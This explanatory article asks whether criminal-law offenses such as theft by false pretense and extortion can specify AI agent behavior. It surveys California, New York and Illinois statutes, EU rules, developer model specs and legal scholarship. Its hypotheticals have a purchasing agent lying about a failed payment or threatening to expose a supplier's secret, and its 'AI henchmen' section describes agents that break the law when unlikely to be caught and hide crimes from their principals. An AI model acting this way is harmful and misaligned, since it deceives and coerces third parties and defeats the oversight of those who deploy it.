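# Can human criminal law categories serve as behavioral specifications for autonomous agents?

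## How criminal law defines an offense

An AI agent pursues a goal by using tools such as email, code or payments, with little step-by-step direction from a person. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practicing lawyers, software that can plan and carry out several steps on its own is closer to an independent actor than earlier generative AI was. An agent's principal is the person or organization it acts for. A company that uses an agent for purchasing has to tell it what to buy and which ways of getting the goods are unacceptable. A behavioral specification states what an agent must and must not do, precisely enough for developers to train the agent on it and for evaluators to score the agent's conduct.

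Criminal law is one possible source of behavioral specifications for autonomous agents. The crime-if-human test is whether an agent's conduct would be a crime if a person had done it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI developers, already applies a version of this test to crimes including extortion and theft by false pretense. Both crimes depend on what the offender intended, knew and caused, and lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can intend or know anything. The requirements for a human offender are more settled, and the disagreement is hard to understand without them.

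### Why a specification writer might borrow from it

Criminal law divides each offense into elements, which are facts the prosecution must prove. If the prosecution fails to prove even one, the defendant is not guilty of that offense, however bad the conduct looks otherwise. An evaluator who uses an offense as a specification therefore gets a list of separate questions and a rule for combining the answers. A specification that says only "deal honestly with suppliers" provides neither, so two evaluators could score the same email differently. One might fail it because a sentence was untrue, while the other might pass it because nobody meant to mislead.

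Much of the vocabulary is ready-made too. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code, a template for states that wanted to rewrite their criminal statutes. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the drafters urged legislatures to drop words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, and to use only four defined terms for states of mind. The Code has no legal force of its own, but according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, its provisions on mental states have shaped American criminal law more than anything else in it. The drafters also supplied rules for filling gaps. For example, where a statute names no mental state for an element, the default is recklessness. Open Casebook's *MPC rules of construction* likens these rules to computer algorithms.

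California's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the state's courts, publishes standard instructions that restate each crime as a numbered list for jurors with no legal training. Jurors apply the list to the evidence about one event, much as an evaluator would apply a specification to an agent's logs.

Some criminal law definitions fit autonomous agents imperfectly. The Model Penal Code defines an "act" as a bodily movement and recklessness as *consciously* disregarding a risk. If a specification copied either phrase, its scorers would have to decide whether an agent is capable of bodily movement or conscious awareness, which no jury has to decide about a human defendant.

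### The parts of an offense

The act element, or *actus reus*, covers the non-mental parts of an offense: conduct, the circumstances around it and, for some crimes, a result. Receiving stolen goods requires conduct (taking possession of the goods) and a circumstance (the goods were stolen) but no result, while homicide requires a death. Under the Code's general provisions, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Appendix*, the conduct must include a voluntary act, so reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep or hypnosis do not count. Failing to act counts only where the law imposes a duty to act, such as a parent's duty to feed a child.

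The mental element, or *mens rea*, is the state of mind that an offense requires. According to Just Security, most criminal statutes require that defendants were aware of the facts that made their conduct criminal, but not that they knew it was unlawful. A smaller group of offenses, in areas such as export control, requires that defendants knew they were breaking the law.

Prosecutors must prove the defendant's state of mind separately from the act. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 225. Circumstantial Evidence* (2025) explains that they can do this with circumstantial evidence. They usually have to, because few defendants record their intentions. Jurors infer the state of mind from what the defendant did, what the defendant had seen beforehand and who stood to gain. They must also be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt of each fact that supports the inference.

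The act and the mental state must coincide for there to be a crime. The California legislature put this rule into the Penal Code in 1872, and Justia's *CA Penal Code § 20* (2021) requires a "union, or joint operation of act and intent, or criminal negligence" in every crime. Suppose a man borrows money and sincerely promises to repay it, then decides a month later to keep it. He has broken his promise, but the borrowing was not fraud because he did not intend to cheat anyone at the time.

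Causation matters when an offense requires a result. Under the Code, conduct causes a result if the result would not have occurred without it. Remote events such as the defendant's birth also meet this condition, so the Code adds limits. If the offense requires that someone purposely or knowingly caused a harm, the actual harm must fall within what that person intended or foresaw. A defendant who shoots at one person and hits another can still be guilty. So can a defendant whose conduct causes harm in an unexpected way, provided the harm is of the same kind as the one intended or foreseen and is not "too remote or accidental" to bear on guilt. Most states declined to adopt this provision, but they too require an adequate causal link of some sort.

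Criminal law also recognizes defenses. A mistake of fact can be a defense because it removes the mental element. A traveler who takes the wrong suitcase, believing it is her own, does not intend to take someone else's property. Other defenses apply even when the act and mental state are both present. Under the Code, duress excuses a person coerced by unlawful force, or the threat of it, that a person of reasonable firmness could not have resisted. The "choice of evils" defense justifies conduct that the actor believes necessary to avoid a harm greater than the one the statute is meant to prevent, such as breaking into a cabin to survive a blizzard. Severe mental illness can also remove responsibility. A specification that copied the definitions of crimes without the defenses would prohibit breaking into the cabin even to survive.

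### Four levels of mental state, and none

The Code's four levels, from most to least blameworthy, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. In each example below, a contractor blows up an old warehouse and kills a watchman inside.

| Level | State of mind toward a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | The contractor sets off the charges in order to kill the watchman |
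| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | The contractor only wants the site cleared, but has seen the watchman go in and expects the blast to kill him |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The contractor knows that people sometimes sleep in the building and sends nobody to look |
| Negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it | It never occurs to the contractor that someone might be inside |

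Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so ordinary carelessness is not enough for either. They differ in whether the person is aware of the risk. The difference between purpose and knowledge is smaller. If a contractor does not want the watchman dead but is virtually certain that he will die, lawyers also call this oblique intent, and for many offenses the law treats the contractor the same as one who wanted the death.

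Under the Code, proof of a higher level of culpability always satisfies a lower one. The required level can differ between elements of the same offense, so a lawyer asks about the person's state of mind toward each element separately. A person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it doesn't exist. This rule makes it harder to escape liability by avoiding finding out. A purpose can also be conditional. A burglar who means to hurt the homeowner only if the homeowner wakes up still has the purpose of hurting him.

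Strict liability requires no mental element for at least one part of the act element. The Code limits it to minor violations and to statutes outside the Code whose legislators plainly intended it. Some writers want to judge agents under strict liability.

California never adopted this scheme as a whole. Its courts use an older distinction between general intent, which means intending to do the prohibited act, and specific intent, which means having some further aim or mental state. The terms confuse people, and in a 2024 case, *People v. Canales*, an appeal court called their use in a standard instruction unnecessary and potentially "mischievous". A committee then proposed, in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal Jury Instructions* (2025), dropping them from what jurors hear and describing the required mental state directly. A specification based on California crimes would be clearer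 if it did the same.

### Theft by false pretense and extortion

California's definition of theft covers much more than carrying things off. Under section 484 of the Penal Code (FindLaw, 2025), a person who "knowingly and designedly" defrauds someone of money, labor or property by a false representation is guilty of theft. Section 518, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2025), defines extortion as obtaining property or anything else of value from another person with their consent, even if entirely unwilling, through a wrongful use of force or fear. The section also covers forcing a public officer to perform an official act.

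The table splits up the elements in two standard jury instructions from the Judicial Council of California, *CALCRIM No. 1804. Theft by False Pretense* (2025) and *CALCRIM No. 1830. Extortion by Threat or Force* (2025), and marks what each part concerns.

| Offense | What the prosecution must prove | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by false pretense | The defendant made a false representation or pretense to the owner of property | Act |
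| | The defendant did so knowingly and meant to deceive | Mind |
| | The defendant meant to persuade the owner to give up possession and ownership | Mind |
| | The owner gave up possession and ownership | Result |
| | The owner did so because of relying on the pretense | Result (causation) |
| Extortion by threat | The defendant threatened an unlawful injury, an accusation of crime, or the exposure of a secret or disgrace | Act |
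| | The defendant meant to use the fear to obtain consent to hand over something of value | Mind |
| | The other person consented because of the threat | Result (causation) |
| | The other person then handed it over because of the threat | Result (causation) |

Jurors may find a pretense where the defendant, intending to deceive, knowingly made a false statement, recklessly made one without information that would justify believing it, stayed silent despite a duty to speak, or made a promise without intending to keep it. A statement's falsity does not by itself prove intent to deceive, nor does breaking a promise prove that the defendant never intended to keep it. Section 532 of the Penal Code, in FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* (2025), bars conviction on spoken words alone. Conviction requires a false document or token, a written record of the pretense from the defendant, two witnesses,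 or one witness and corroborating circumstances.

The causal link must be stronger in extortion than in theft by false pretense. In theft by false pretense, the falsehood must be an important part of the owner's reason for giving up the property, but it can be one reason among several. Extortion requires the threat to be the *controlling* reason for the other person's consent.

### The supplier case

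A company tells its purchasing agent to obtain parts by Friday. The agent tries to pay a supplier, but its log shows that the payment failed. It then writes to the supplier that the payment has gone out, and the supplier ships $40,000 of goods. In a variant, the agent threatens to publish a damaging fact about the supplier unless the supplier ships the goods.

If the buyer were a human employee with the same deadline, the same failed payment on record and the same email, the act would be easy to establish, because she told the supplier that money was on its way when it was not. An email under her name would probably satisfy the rule about written evidence. If it did not, the testimony of the supplier's clerk together with the bank record should.

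The email and the supplier's loss are the same in the three cases below, but whether the buyer meant to deceive depends on what she had seen. If she opened the failure notice five minutes before writing her email, a jury could easily infer that she knew the statement was false. If she had seen a screen confirming the payment, and the bank rejected it an hour later without her noticing, she made an honest mistake and committed no theft. If she never checked, the case falls between these two. Her statement could count as reckless, since she had no information to justify it, but the jurors must still find an intent to deceive. Presumably they would have to conclude that she wanted the supplier to take as fact something she knew she had not verified.

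The instruction also requires that she was trying to get the parts. The Friday deadline suggests that she was. This would be less likely if she had typed "paid" into an internal form to clear it from her list, and the company's software had copied the entry to the supplier without her knowledge. The instruction does not require that she meant never to pay. Under its wording, it would be no defense that she planned to send the money the following week, or that the parts went to her employer and she gained nothing.

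Suppose she believed the email when she wrote it on Monday, learned on Tuesday that the payment had failed, and said nothing while the supplier loaded the truck. Any intent to deceive would then have come after her only false statement. The prosecution would have to argue that she had a duty to correct the email, because silence is a pretense only where such a duty exists.

The result is the supplier's decision to ship, which must rest on the email. If the supplier lets all its regular customers pay within thirty days and would have shipped regardless, there was no reliance and therefore no completed theft. The same is true if the supplier ignored the email and relied only on checking its own bank account, which it misread. Either way, she could still be guilty of attempted theft, because an attempt requires no reliance. Ownership of the goods must also pass. If the supplier hands over only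 possession, the offense is a closely related one called theft by trick, although a seller who keeps a security interest in the goods can still be the victim of a false pretense. If every element is met, the amount makes the offense grand theft, for which the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1801. Grand and Petty Theft* (2025) gives a threshold of $950.

Her instructions would not help her much. A deadline, or even the fear of losing her job, does not meet the Code's definition of duress because neither involves unlawful force. A choice-of-evils defense is conceivable if the parts were for a hospital's ventilators and patients would otherwise have died, but it seems unlikely if the parts were for an assembly line.

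In the variant, the buyer writes that she will publish the damaging fact unless the parts leave the warehouse. Justia's *CA Penal Code § 519* (2024) lists exposing a secret among the threats that can amount to extortion, along with exposing someone to disgrace and reporting someone's immigration status. The jury instruction defines a secret as a fact that is unknown to the public, or to someone with an interest in it, and harmful enough that the threatened person would be likely to pay to keep it quiet. The threat can amount to extortion even if the fact is true. It can do so even if she was legally free to publish the fact, because the instruction's exception for threats to do what one has a legal right to do applies to threats of unlawful injury, not to threats to expose a secret.

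Most of the evidence of intent is in the wording of her email, because "ship or I publish" shows that she meant to use fear to get the parts shipped. Her best argument is probably about causation. She is not guilty of completed extortion if the supplier had already decided to ship and the threat was not the controlling reason for its consent. An honest belief that the supplier owed her company the parts would not be a defense, since California courts have held for over a century that nobody may collect a debt by extortion.

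A prosecutor who could not prove why the supplier shipped could bring another charge. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 1831. Extortion by Threatening Letter* (2025), sending a threatening letter "or other writing" with the intent to obtain property through fear is a crime in itself. The crime is complete once the letter is sent, even if the recipient never receives it or gives anything up.

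## Laws and company rules that already use the test

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have written the crime-if-human test into statutes on frontier models, the AI models that take the most computing power to train. The statutes use the test to describe one kind of catastrophe that developers must plan for and report. They do not make an agent a defendant. The earliest bills identified crimes by the mental state they require, whereas the statutes name particular crimes.

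### From mental states to a list of crimes

An early version of the test appears in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". One form of critical harm was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, caused by a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct also had to be a Penal Code crime "if committed by a human", and the crime had to require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Soliciting or abetting such a crime also counted.

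The bill's wording covered many crimes, including murder, theft, arson, kidnapping and involuntary manslaughter, but not strict liability offenses. Its list of mental states omitted knowledge, so it is unclear whether the bill covered receiving stolen goods, where the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the goods were stolen.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, originally had almost the same wording. It set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and required that the model act with "no meaningful human intervention". Harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could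 reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on a new law. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a briefing for legislators, the bill that followed put the group's recommendations into effect and was much narrower than SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Where SB 1047 referred to mental states, SB 53 lists four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft, "including theft by false pretense". Cyberattacks appear in the same clause but outside the comparison with a human, so applying the clause to them doesn't require deciding whether a human hacker would have been guilty of a crime.

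New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The March 2026 amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and copied California's clause on crimes word for word. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

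Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on the same day and has the same clause on crimes as the other two statutes. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three statutes a de facto national standard because developers release the same models across the country.

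A list of named crimes is easier to apply than a category, but it leaves gaps. Suppose an agent running a chemical plant vents toxic gas and kills sixty people. A human operator who did the same through gross carelessness might be guilty of involuntary manslaughter, which would have been enough under SB 1047. Under SB 53, the conduct would have to amount to murder or assault, and a careless operator who never thought about the danger would probably be guilty of neither.

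The list also keeps the mental element, because all four crimes require one. A developer now has to look for it in the definitions of the crimes, which vary by state. New York's penal law calls theft larceny, and Illinois prosecutes theft by false pretense as theft by deception. None of the three statutes specifies whose definitions to use.

### The Illinois bill that would have protected developers

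Illinois legislators also considered using the test for the opposite purpose, to shield developers from liability. SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers who did not cause a critical harm intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a transparency report. Critical harm again required 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The bill covered a broader range of crimes than any of the other texts, because it counted any offense that requires intent, recklessness or negligence, even if the negligence is not gross.

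A broader set of crimes gives developers more to do under a law that imposes duties, but under SB 3444 it would have increased the number of disasters for which victims could not hold the developer liable.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed SB 3444 and that experts thought it unlikely to pass. A month later, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the bill's liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to a news report reprinted in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026). By then, both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and then, on May 22, returned the bill to its Assignments Committee without a recorded vote.

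The table compares the texts.

| Text | Conduct that counts if a human had done it | Human involvement | Harm | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Penal Code crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Limited | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Limits on releasing models |
| RAISE Act, original text | Penal law crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | None that is meaningful | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Limits on releasing models |
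| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Murder, assault, extortion, theft | None that is meaningful | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Planning and reporting |
| SB 3444 (stalled) | Any offense requiring intent, recklessness or negligence | None that is meaningful | At least 100 people or $1 billion | Protection from liability |

### What the laws require of developers

The three statutes apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Conduct that meets the crime-if-human test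 is one of three ways a model could cause such an incident. The others are giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers have to apply the test at two points. Before releasing a model, they must summarize what they found about its catastrophic risks, which could include whether the model might carry out extortion on a huge scale by itself. If a catastrophe happens, they must report it as a critical safety incident. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

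Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties under these provisions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making misleading statements. It can't be penalized under these provisions just because its model extorted someone, although other laws may make it liable for that.

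The original RAISE Act was much stricter. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A finding that a model might commit serious crimes could therefore have prevented its deployment. Under the amended act, the developer has to disclose the finding and explain how it is responding.

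Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when their duty to publish a framework also begins. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the statute and does not have to decide whether any model's conduct was criminal.

The $40,000 loss in the supplier case is far below the $1 billion threshold, which would take more than 25,000 such losses to exceed. That is conceivable if thousands of companies use the same purchasing agent and it has the same fault everywhere, but the losses would have to arise from a single incident, and the statutes do not define what counts as one. The case also would not count if a manager had reviewed each email before it was sent, because the agent would have had meaningful human oversight. These statutes offer very little as a behavioral specification for everyday work, because a developer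 could comply with all of them while its agents regularly cheated suppliers out of small sums.

### Three readings of "if committed by a human"

The statutes also don't specify the imagined human's state of mind. The comparison with a human does answer one objection a developer could raise, that a model has no mind and so cannot do anything that amounts to theft or extortion. On that reading the clause would cover only cyberattacks, and courts avoid interpretations that leave most of a clause without effect. So either the mental element does not apply, or there must be some basis for assigning the imagined human a state of mind.

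On the outward-conduct reading, an evaluator ignores the mental element of the crime and checks only the act element, meaning what the agent did and what followed. SB 53's wording gives this reading some support because it refers to "the conduct" as if a human had committed it. But the conduct must "constitute the crime", and theft by false pretense requires an intent to deceive.

Under the same-information reading, the evaluator imagines a human in the agent's place, with the same instructions, messages and records, and infers what that person would have known and intended, much as a jury would. This doesn't require knowing how the model works internally. But people and models use the same information differently. A model may take into account a line on page 300 that a person would overlook, or miss something that would be obvious to any clerk.

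The third reading assumes that the human in the test has the agent's functional mental states, which are defined by their role in producing behavior, whether or not anything is felt. An agent has something like a belief that the payment failed if it plans around the failure, for example by scheduling a second attempt. It has something like an intent to deceive if it writes the email to make the supplier think the payment didn't fail. This reading is the closest of the three to the standard criminal law applies to people, but it is also the hardest to apply, because the evaluator needs evidence about why the agent acted.

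The table applies the readings to versions of the supplier case. It assumes that the supplier shipped the parts because of the email.

| What happened | Outward conduct only | Human with the same information | Human with the agent's functional mental states |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the failure notice, then writes that it has paid | Theft | Theft | Theft, if it treated the payment as failed and wrote the email to get the parts |
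| A screen confirms the payment, and the bank rejects it an hour later | Theft | Not theft | Not theft |
| The failure notice is in the log, but the software has cut it from the text the agent can see | Theft | Depends on whether "information" means the whole log or only the visible part | Probably not theft |
| The log shows an error code that few buyers would understand, but the agent treats the payment as failed | Theft | Probably not theft | Theft, if it wrote the email to get the parts |
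| The agent threatens to publish a damaging fact unless the supplier ships | Extortion | Extortion | Extortion, if it made the threat to get the parts |

The readings mostly agree about the threat, whose wording gives away its purpose, but not about the false email.

Under the outward-conduct reading, the agent never has an excuse in these examples, even when it relied on a screen that any careful buyer would have trusted. Ordinary business messages could also count as extortion. Suppose an agent warns a supplier that it will have to tell customers who caused a delay, and the supplier ships at once to avoid embarrassment. The warning has the outward form of a threat to expose someone to disgrace.

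The error code is the most awkward example for the same-information reading. The agent understood that the payment had failed and acted on that, yet it is excused because the imagined buyer could not have understood the code. Giving the buyer the agent's expertise could fix this, but she would no longer be an ordinary human, and someone would have to decide how much of the agent's ability to give her.

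These differences could determine whether a developer has to file a report. Suppose thousands of copies of a purchasing agent rely on the same faulty payment screen, and suppliers lose more than $1 billion of goods in what everyone accepts was a single incident. On the outward-conduct reading this is theft, and California gives the developer 15 days to report it. On the other two readings it is an honest mistake, and this clause does not require a report. If the agents had seen failure notices and carried on, the developer might have to find out how the notices influenced thousands of emails before it could decide whether the incident was theft on the functional reading.

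The same-information reading probably fits the statutes best. It keeps the comparison with a human and all the elements of the crime, and it relies on records that a developer can collect within a reporting deadline. A cautious developer might still screen incidents by outward conduct first, since filing an unnecessary report is less harmful to it than failing to file a required one.

### The European approach

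The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers more than crimes. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A March 2025 draft listed "lawlessness" among the model propensities that could create systemic risk, and the final code of July 2025 kept it. A model is lawless in this sense if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people it affects.

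This resembles the crime-if-human test but also covers contract and consumer law. The words "similarly situated" suggest a person in the agent's circumstances, which is close to the same-information reading. Suppose the agent never checked whether the payment went through. It is hard to say whether a human buyer who did the same would be guilty of theft, but much easier to conclude that she showed too little regard for the supplier's interests. However, the code treats lawlessness as a factor in developers' risk assessments and does not attach a penalty to each lawless act.

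The EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques to distort people's behavior and cause significant harm. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission explained that a system can fall under this prohibition even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. The system might have learned the techniques from its training data, or because they earned rewards during training. The guidelines are not binding, and the prohibition applies to companies, not to the system as an offender. Still, they show that a regulator can call a system's techniques purposeful without first finding a person who had the purpose.

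### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers also write their own behavioral specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which has included a rule on complying with applicable laws since its first version in 2024. The 2025 versions prohibit the assistant from engaging in illegal activity, including by taking illegal actions itself, and neither users nor businesses that build on the model can override this. The rule resembles proposals for law-following AI, meaning agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means.

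Criminal statutes apply to persons, however, so it is unclear what it means for an assistant to act illegally. The natural way to apply the rule is to ask whether the action would be illegal for a person, but that question can be read in the same three ways. An evaluator who scored the supplier email under the Model Spec's rule on illegal acts would still have to decide whether an honest mistake about the payment counts.

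Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, relies less on the law. It absolutely prohibits a few actions, such as helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, and otherwise leaves decisions to Claude's judgment, with the rule of law as one of many values to weigh. It also uses the standard of a conscientious professional, who follows relevant laws and does not deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude should refuse to help a business take clearly illegal actions against its own users, even if the business instructs it to. Anthropic does not treat legality as sufficient, because the law may fail to prevent some terrible acts, and it wants Claude's conscience to be a backstop in those cases.

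For the supplier email, the constitution's standard of honesty matters more than its references to law. An agent that knows the payment failed should not write that the money has gone out, even if the supplier would have shipped the parts anyway and no theft was completed.

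## The view that agents should be held to the criminal law as people are

The statutes in California, New York and Illinois compare an agent with a human only to describe a disaster that a company must plan for. Some legal scholars take the comparison much further. One group argues that an AI system can meet every element of a crime, including the mental element. Another argues that developers should build agents to obey the criminal law, even if no court could convict an agent of breaking it. Both groups would hold the purchasing agent to the same rule as a human buyer, who may not get goods by lying about payment.

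### Guilt without a human mind

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli scholar of criminal law, described three models of liability in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). In the model he calls perpetration by another, the machine is an innocent instrument, like a child whom an adult sends to steal. The guilty party is the person who used it, such as a programmer whose software makes a factory robot burn the factory at night.

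The natural-probable-consequence model covers people who did not plan the offense but should have foreseen it. Hallevy imagines an autopilot, programmed to protect its mission, that kills the pilot when he tries to turn back from a storm. A careless programmer would be guilty only if negligence is sufficient for the crime. A programmer who had built the system to commit some other crime would be liable for the killing as if he had intended it. Under the direct liability model, the machine itself is guilty.

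Direct liability depends on undemanding definitions of mental states. For Hallevy, knowledge means receiving factual data and understanding it, and specific intent means having a purpose and acting on it. Machines may be incapable of love or hatred, but few crimes require either. He also draws rough parallels to human defenses and punishments, comparing a malfunction to insanity, a computer virus to intoxication, and deleting the software to the death penalty.

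All three models could apply to the supplier case. If a manager told the agent to lie, the manager is guilty and the agent is an instrument. If the manager only set the deadline, but had ignored signs that the agent made up payments, he was careless but would probably not be guilty of anything, since theft by false pretense requires an intent to deceive. If the agent read the failure notice and wrote the email to get the parts, direct liability would make the agent guilty.

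Much depends on what Hallevy means by understanding. If processing a reading is enough, then a thermostat knows how warm the room is, but if understanding requires more than that, his definition doesn't settle the point in dispute.

Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor set a stricter test in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2020). They consider separately whether an AI system can perform the criminal act, whether it can have the required state of mind, and whether it has the mental capacities that make someone responsible at all. Criminal law requires similar capacities of people, which is why a three-year-old who deliberately takes another child's toy is not a thief. Lagioia and Sartor think software can have states that work like beliefs, goals and intentions, but it would still need those capacities to be criminally responsible.

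They discuss the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that a Swiss art group ran in 2014. Every week the bot spent up to $100 in bitcoin on a random item from an online black market and had it sent to a gallery in St. Gallen. Its purchases included ecstasy pills and a scan of a Hungarian passport. The police seized the exhibits in January 2015, but the prosecutor later returned everything except the pills and charged nobody.

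The bot carried out the outward act of buying illegal drugs, but it is hard to find anything more than that act, because the bot chose at random and could not recognize that an item was illegal or avoid it for that reason. A purchasing agent built on a current language model is a much harder case because it can read the listing, identify the law the purchase would break and decline to buy.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), take on the objection that a system without a mind isn't eligible for punishment. They offer three answers:

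- The law could impute the mental state of a developer, owner or user to the system, much as courts impute an employee's intent to a company.
- Legislators could create strict liability offenses for AI systems.
- Courts could find the mental state in the system itself, for example by asking whether it steers toward a result and adjusts when something gets in the way.

Imputing a human's mental state to the agent does not help when no human had the mental state the crime requires. If the manager never wanted the supplier deceived, there is no intent to impute. Abbott and Sarch are most interested in such cases, where the harm cannot be traced to a guilty person. Only their third answer would leave the ordinary definition of theft intact in these cases.

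Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing an AI system would be coherent, but they recommend against it. Punishment might deter developers, who would lose a valuable system, and it might give victims some satisfaction. But it would have serious drawbacks, including pressure to treat AI systems as legal persons. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability, and suggest that every system could have a designated person who answers for it. A specification writer can reject punishment and still accept their account of how an agent could meet a mental element.

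### Law-following agents and henchmen

Developers can train an agent to obey the law, so they do not need to threaten it with punishment. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out legal ones. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything an expert can do at a computer. These agents would be loyal to their principals, but only within the law. Human agents are already in this position, since an employee has no duty to obey an unlawful instruction and is personally liable if they do.

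Earlier scholars mostly assumed that programmers would have to translate each legal rule into code. Language models can read the rules as written, and they have become much better at applying them. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), from a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got a B at best on law school exams in 2022, while its o3 model received several A+ grades in 2025.

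O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following agents with "AI henchmen", loyal agents that break the law whenever doing so serves the principal. A henchman still avoids crimes that would do its principal more harm than good, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

A henchman with a failed payment and a Friday deadline would work out the likely consequences of lying to the supplier. It might well be honest with a large supplier, which would notice the missing money within days and send its lawyers. It would be more likely to lie to a small supplier abroad that could not afford to sue, whereas a law-following agent would not lie to either.

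AI henchmen could be better at crime than people. They have no selfish reason to testify against their principal in exchange for a lighter sentence, and their memories might be erasable. They might even hide their crimes from the principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect considerable demand for such agents if nothing prevents their sale, because every legal constraint on an agent makes it a little less useful to its principal.

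The contrast comes from legal philosophy. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that anyone who wants to know the law should look at it as would a "bad man" who cares only about the penalties. The English philosopher H.L.A. Hart later described an "internal point of view", which people take when they use a legal rule to guide their own conduct and to judge other people's, even if they doubt that the rule is morally right. A henchman treats the law as Holmes's bad man does, except that the penalties it worries about are its principal's. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to act as a person who takes the internal point of view would, but leave open whether an agent can really have such an attitude. They think bad agents, unlike bad people, are avoidable because people design them.

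Both kinds of agent would behave well where crime is likely to be caught, so an evaluator could not tell them apart by watching them there. They would behave differently only when a crime would benefit them and seemed unlikely to be noticed.

O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about agents that work for governments, because these agents, unlike human officials, don't risk prosecution or a lawsuit when they break the law. In one of their examples, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to withhold medicine from a disrespectful prisoner, whose eyesight is permanently damaged as a result. The state is immune from lawsuits, but the prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably cover the damages. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the medical staff were deceived, and the state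 is still immune.

They also point out that a president who wanted to become a dictator would need the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, some of whom would refuse. A government staffed by henchmen would not have this safeguard.

### Duties without rights

An agent cannot break a law that does not apply to it, so O'Keefe and colleagues propose a new legal status, the "legal actor". A legal actor has legal duties, and its actions count in law as its own, but it need not have any rights.

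Adults and companies have both rights and duties, but it is possible to have one without the other. Young children have rights but few duties, because they cannot yet reason about what they owe to others and act accordingly. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an agent can do this, whether or not it has interests worth protecting. They think it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and could tell that someone was about to use it for murder, even though nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing.

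The main historical precedent for beings with duties and no rights is slavery, which O'Keefe and colleagues mention for completeness and reject as a model. They concede that once agents matter to the economy, people may be strongly tempted to give them rights as well.

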